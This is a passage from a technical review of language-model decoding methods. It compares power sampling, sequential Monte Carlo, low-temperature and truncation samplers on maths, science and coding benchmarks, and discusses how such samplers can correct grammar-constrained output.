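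Such results are hard to compare across papers. With pure sampling, Qwen2.5 7B solved 49.8% of MATH500 in Karan and Du's test but 35.9% in Zhou and colleagues', a larger gap than between any two of the advanced samplers. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own versions of the main methods and running them all with the same prompts and scoring. The percentages below are their results for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, averaged over at least eight runs, and AIME refers to the 2026 contest.

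| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 50.1 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 4.8 |
| Temperature 1/α | 68.3 | 55.8 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 78.9 | 55.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Rollouts | 78.2 | 51.2 | 32.5 | 10.6 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, random cuts | 73.1 | 59.8 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, cuts at entropy rises | 79.0 | 59.9 | 34.1 | 13.1 |

The whole-text methods clearly beat a low temperature on the two maths tests. On science questions they improve on it by at most a point, and on programming two of the four methods do worse. With the newer Qwen3 8B base model, a low temperature alone scored 77.3% on MATH500, and the best sampler scored 80.2%.

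### Paying the cost once, in training

A model can also learn to imitate the compute-intensive sampler, so that each later answer takes no more computation than an ordinary one. Tomihari and Sato ran Karan and Du's method on 500 maths problems outside the test set, then briefly trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on its own power-sampled solutions. This did not require checking whether the solutions were right.

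| Sampling method | Original model, MATH500 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| Power sampling | 71.4 | – |

With pure sampling, the trained model scores well below power sampling, so it has not fully learned the power distribution. At a low temperature, it scores less than a point higher than power sampling, and that gap is about the size of the error on either score. But it reaches that score by writing each answer only once.

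Tomihari and Sato also connect the power distribution to reinforcement learning. If the reward for a text is its own log-likelihood, and each nat of divergence from the original model carries a penalty of β, the optimal result of training is exactly the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A power of 4 therefore corresponds to β = 1/3. This reward does not measure whether a text is true. To illustrate this, they ran power sampling on a network with random weights, and the likelihood of its texts rose while its accuracy stayed at zero.

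### When the likelier answer is wrong

Raising the power α improves accuracy on a question when correct answers tend to be more likely under the model than wrong ones, and reduces it when they tend to be less likely. Tomihari and Sato prove that accuracy changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood among the sampler's answers to that question.

Sampling whole texts in proportion to a power of their probability can hurt even when most of the model's answers are right. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a total probability of 0.6, spread over 60 wordings at 0.01 each, and wrong answers have 0.4, spread over ten wordings at 0.04 each. Pure sampling is right 60% of the time. With a power of 4, each wrong text becomes 256 times as likely as each correct one, and the sampler is right about 2% of the time. A majority vote over many pure samples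 would almost always be right. The power distribution favours tokens with few continuations, whether other tokens have many because the model is confused or because there are many good ways to go on.

Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods: power sampling by rollouts, power sampling by sequential Monte Carlo, beam search, picking the likeliest of up to 32 samples, low temperature, top-k, top-p and epsilon-sampling. Methods that produced likelier answers were not reliably more accurate. The power samplers reliably found likelier texts, but the step-by-step methods often produced less likely texts that were more correct. Even when Zenn and Geiping chose each method's best setting after seeing the results, none consistently beat a temperature of 0.25 across the six benchmarks.

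The link between likelihood and correctness was strongest on MATH500, the benchmark on which the power-sampling papers report many of their largest gains. On a test of following precise instructions, the link was negative for base models. Zenn and Geiping also tried majority votes over power-sampled answers. These mostly did better than ordinary majority votes on MATH500 but mostly did worse on GPQA and MMLU, the two other benchmarks they tried.

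Post-trained models may also have less to gain. In Ahmadi and colleagues' test, Qwen3 4B solved 82.0% of MATH500 with pure sampling and 79.0% with sequential Monte Carlo, which also lowered its GPQA score by 10 points but raised its HumanEval score by 8. In an earlier test by several of the same researchers, sequential Monte Carlo did better on MATH500, solving 77.8% against 73.6% for pure sampling. The earlier test used a power of 4 and 64 drafts, and the later one a power of 2 and 32 drafts. Those settings can't explain the 8-point difference between the two pure sampling scores, because pure sampling uses neither.

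Simpler methods also give much of the benefit. Tomihari and Sato drew answers at a temperature of 0.25 from four random seeds and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. This solved 75.6% of MATH500, against 71.4% for a single power sample, which takes about twice as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared their sampler with this method at equal token budgets, and theirs did better in five of six cases. Whole-text sampling therefore has some advantage, but a fair comparison sets it against several low-temperature samples rather than one.

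### Truncation and grammars

All the gains in accuracy so far have come from raising probabilities to a power, and none from truncating and then rescaling once over whole texts. Of the work in this section, only Zenn and Geiping's study covers top-k and top-p, and it applied both step by step, as usual. The evidence on q* still consists of two conflicting experiments, one by Gareev and colleagues and one by Kempton and Burrell, and neither measured whether answers were correct.

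These methods carry over to truncation if α is set to 1 and the sampler draws each token from the truncated distribution, with probability p(token | h) / Z(h). The factor in sequential Monte Carlo becomes Z(h), and a finished draft's weight is the product of Z along its text. In the four-symbol language, 20% of top-k's drafts start with b and carry half the weight of the rest, so weighting lowers their share to 11%, which is their share under q*. A sampler could also estimate the survival probability by writing a few truncated continuations and averaging their products of Z.

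Such a sampler would make q* practical to sample from for long texts, but it would not remove the loops, boilerplate and early endings that Gareev and colleagues found. A power above one would push open-ended writing even further towards very likely texts.

These methods are better suited to output that must fit a grammar, because q* is the distribution we want in that case. Masking the tokens that would break the grammar distorts the odds as truncation does, and the correction is again a weight of Z per token. Ahmadi and colleagues cite several of these parallel-draft methods, known as particle samplers, for controlled output, including one by Loula and colleagues (2025) for syntax and meaning.

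How much the correction matters depends on how often the model breaks the format by itself. Step-by-step masking and a single rescaling both give every valid text at least its probability under the model, so the two distributions overlap by at least C and their total variation distance is at most 1 − C. In Hollows's test, 97% of a coding model's JSON outputs were valid without any penalty. If pure sampling did as well, the distance would be at most 0.03, and one could sample from the rescaled distribution by discarding invalid outputs and trying again. Under truncation, C can be 10⁻²³, which makes the limit almost 1 and therefore useless.

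When a model often breaks the format, drawing a few weighted drafts removes much of the distortion that masking causes. In the earlier example with five binary digits, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of 5.9% of the time. A draft of 00000 gets a weight of 1/16, and any other draft gets a weight of 1. Drawing two drafts and picking one with probability proportional to its weight lowers the share of 00000 to 28%, and drawing eight lowers it to 7.8%.
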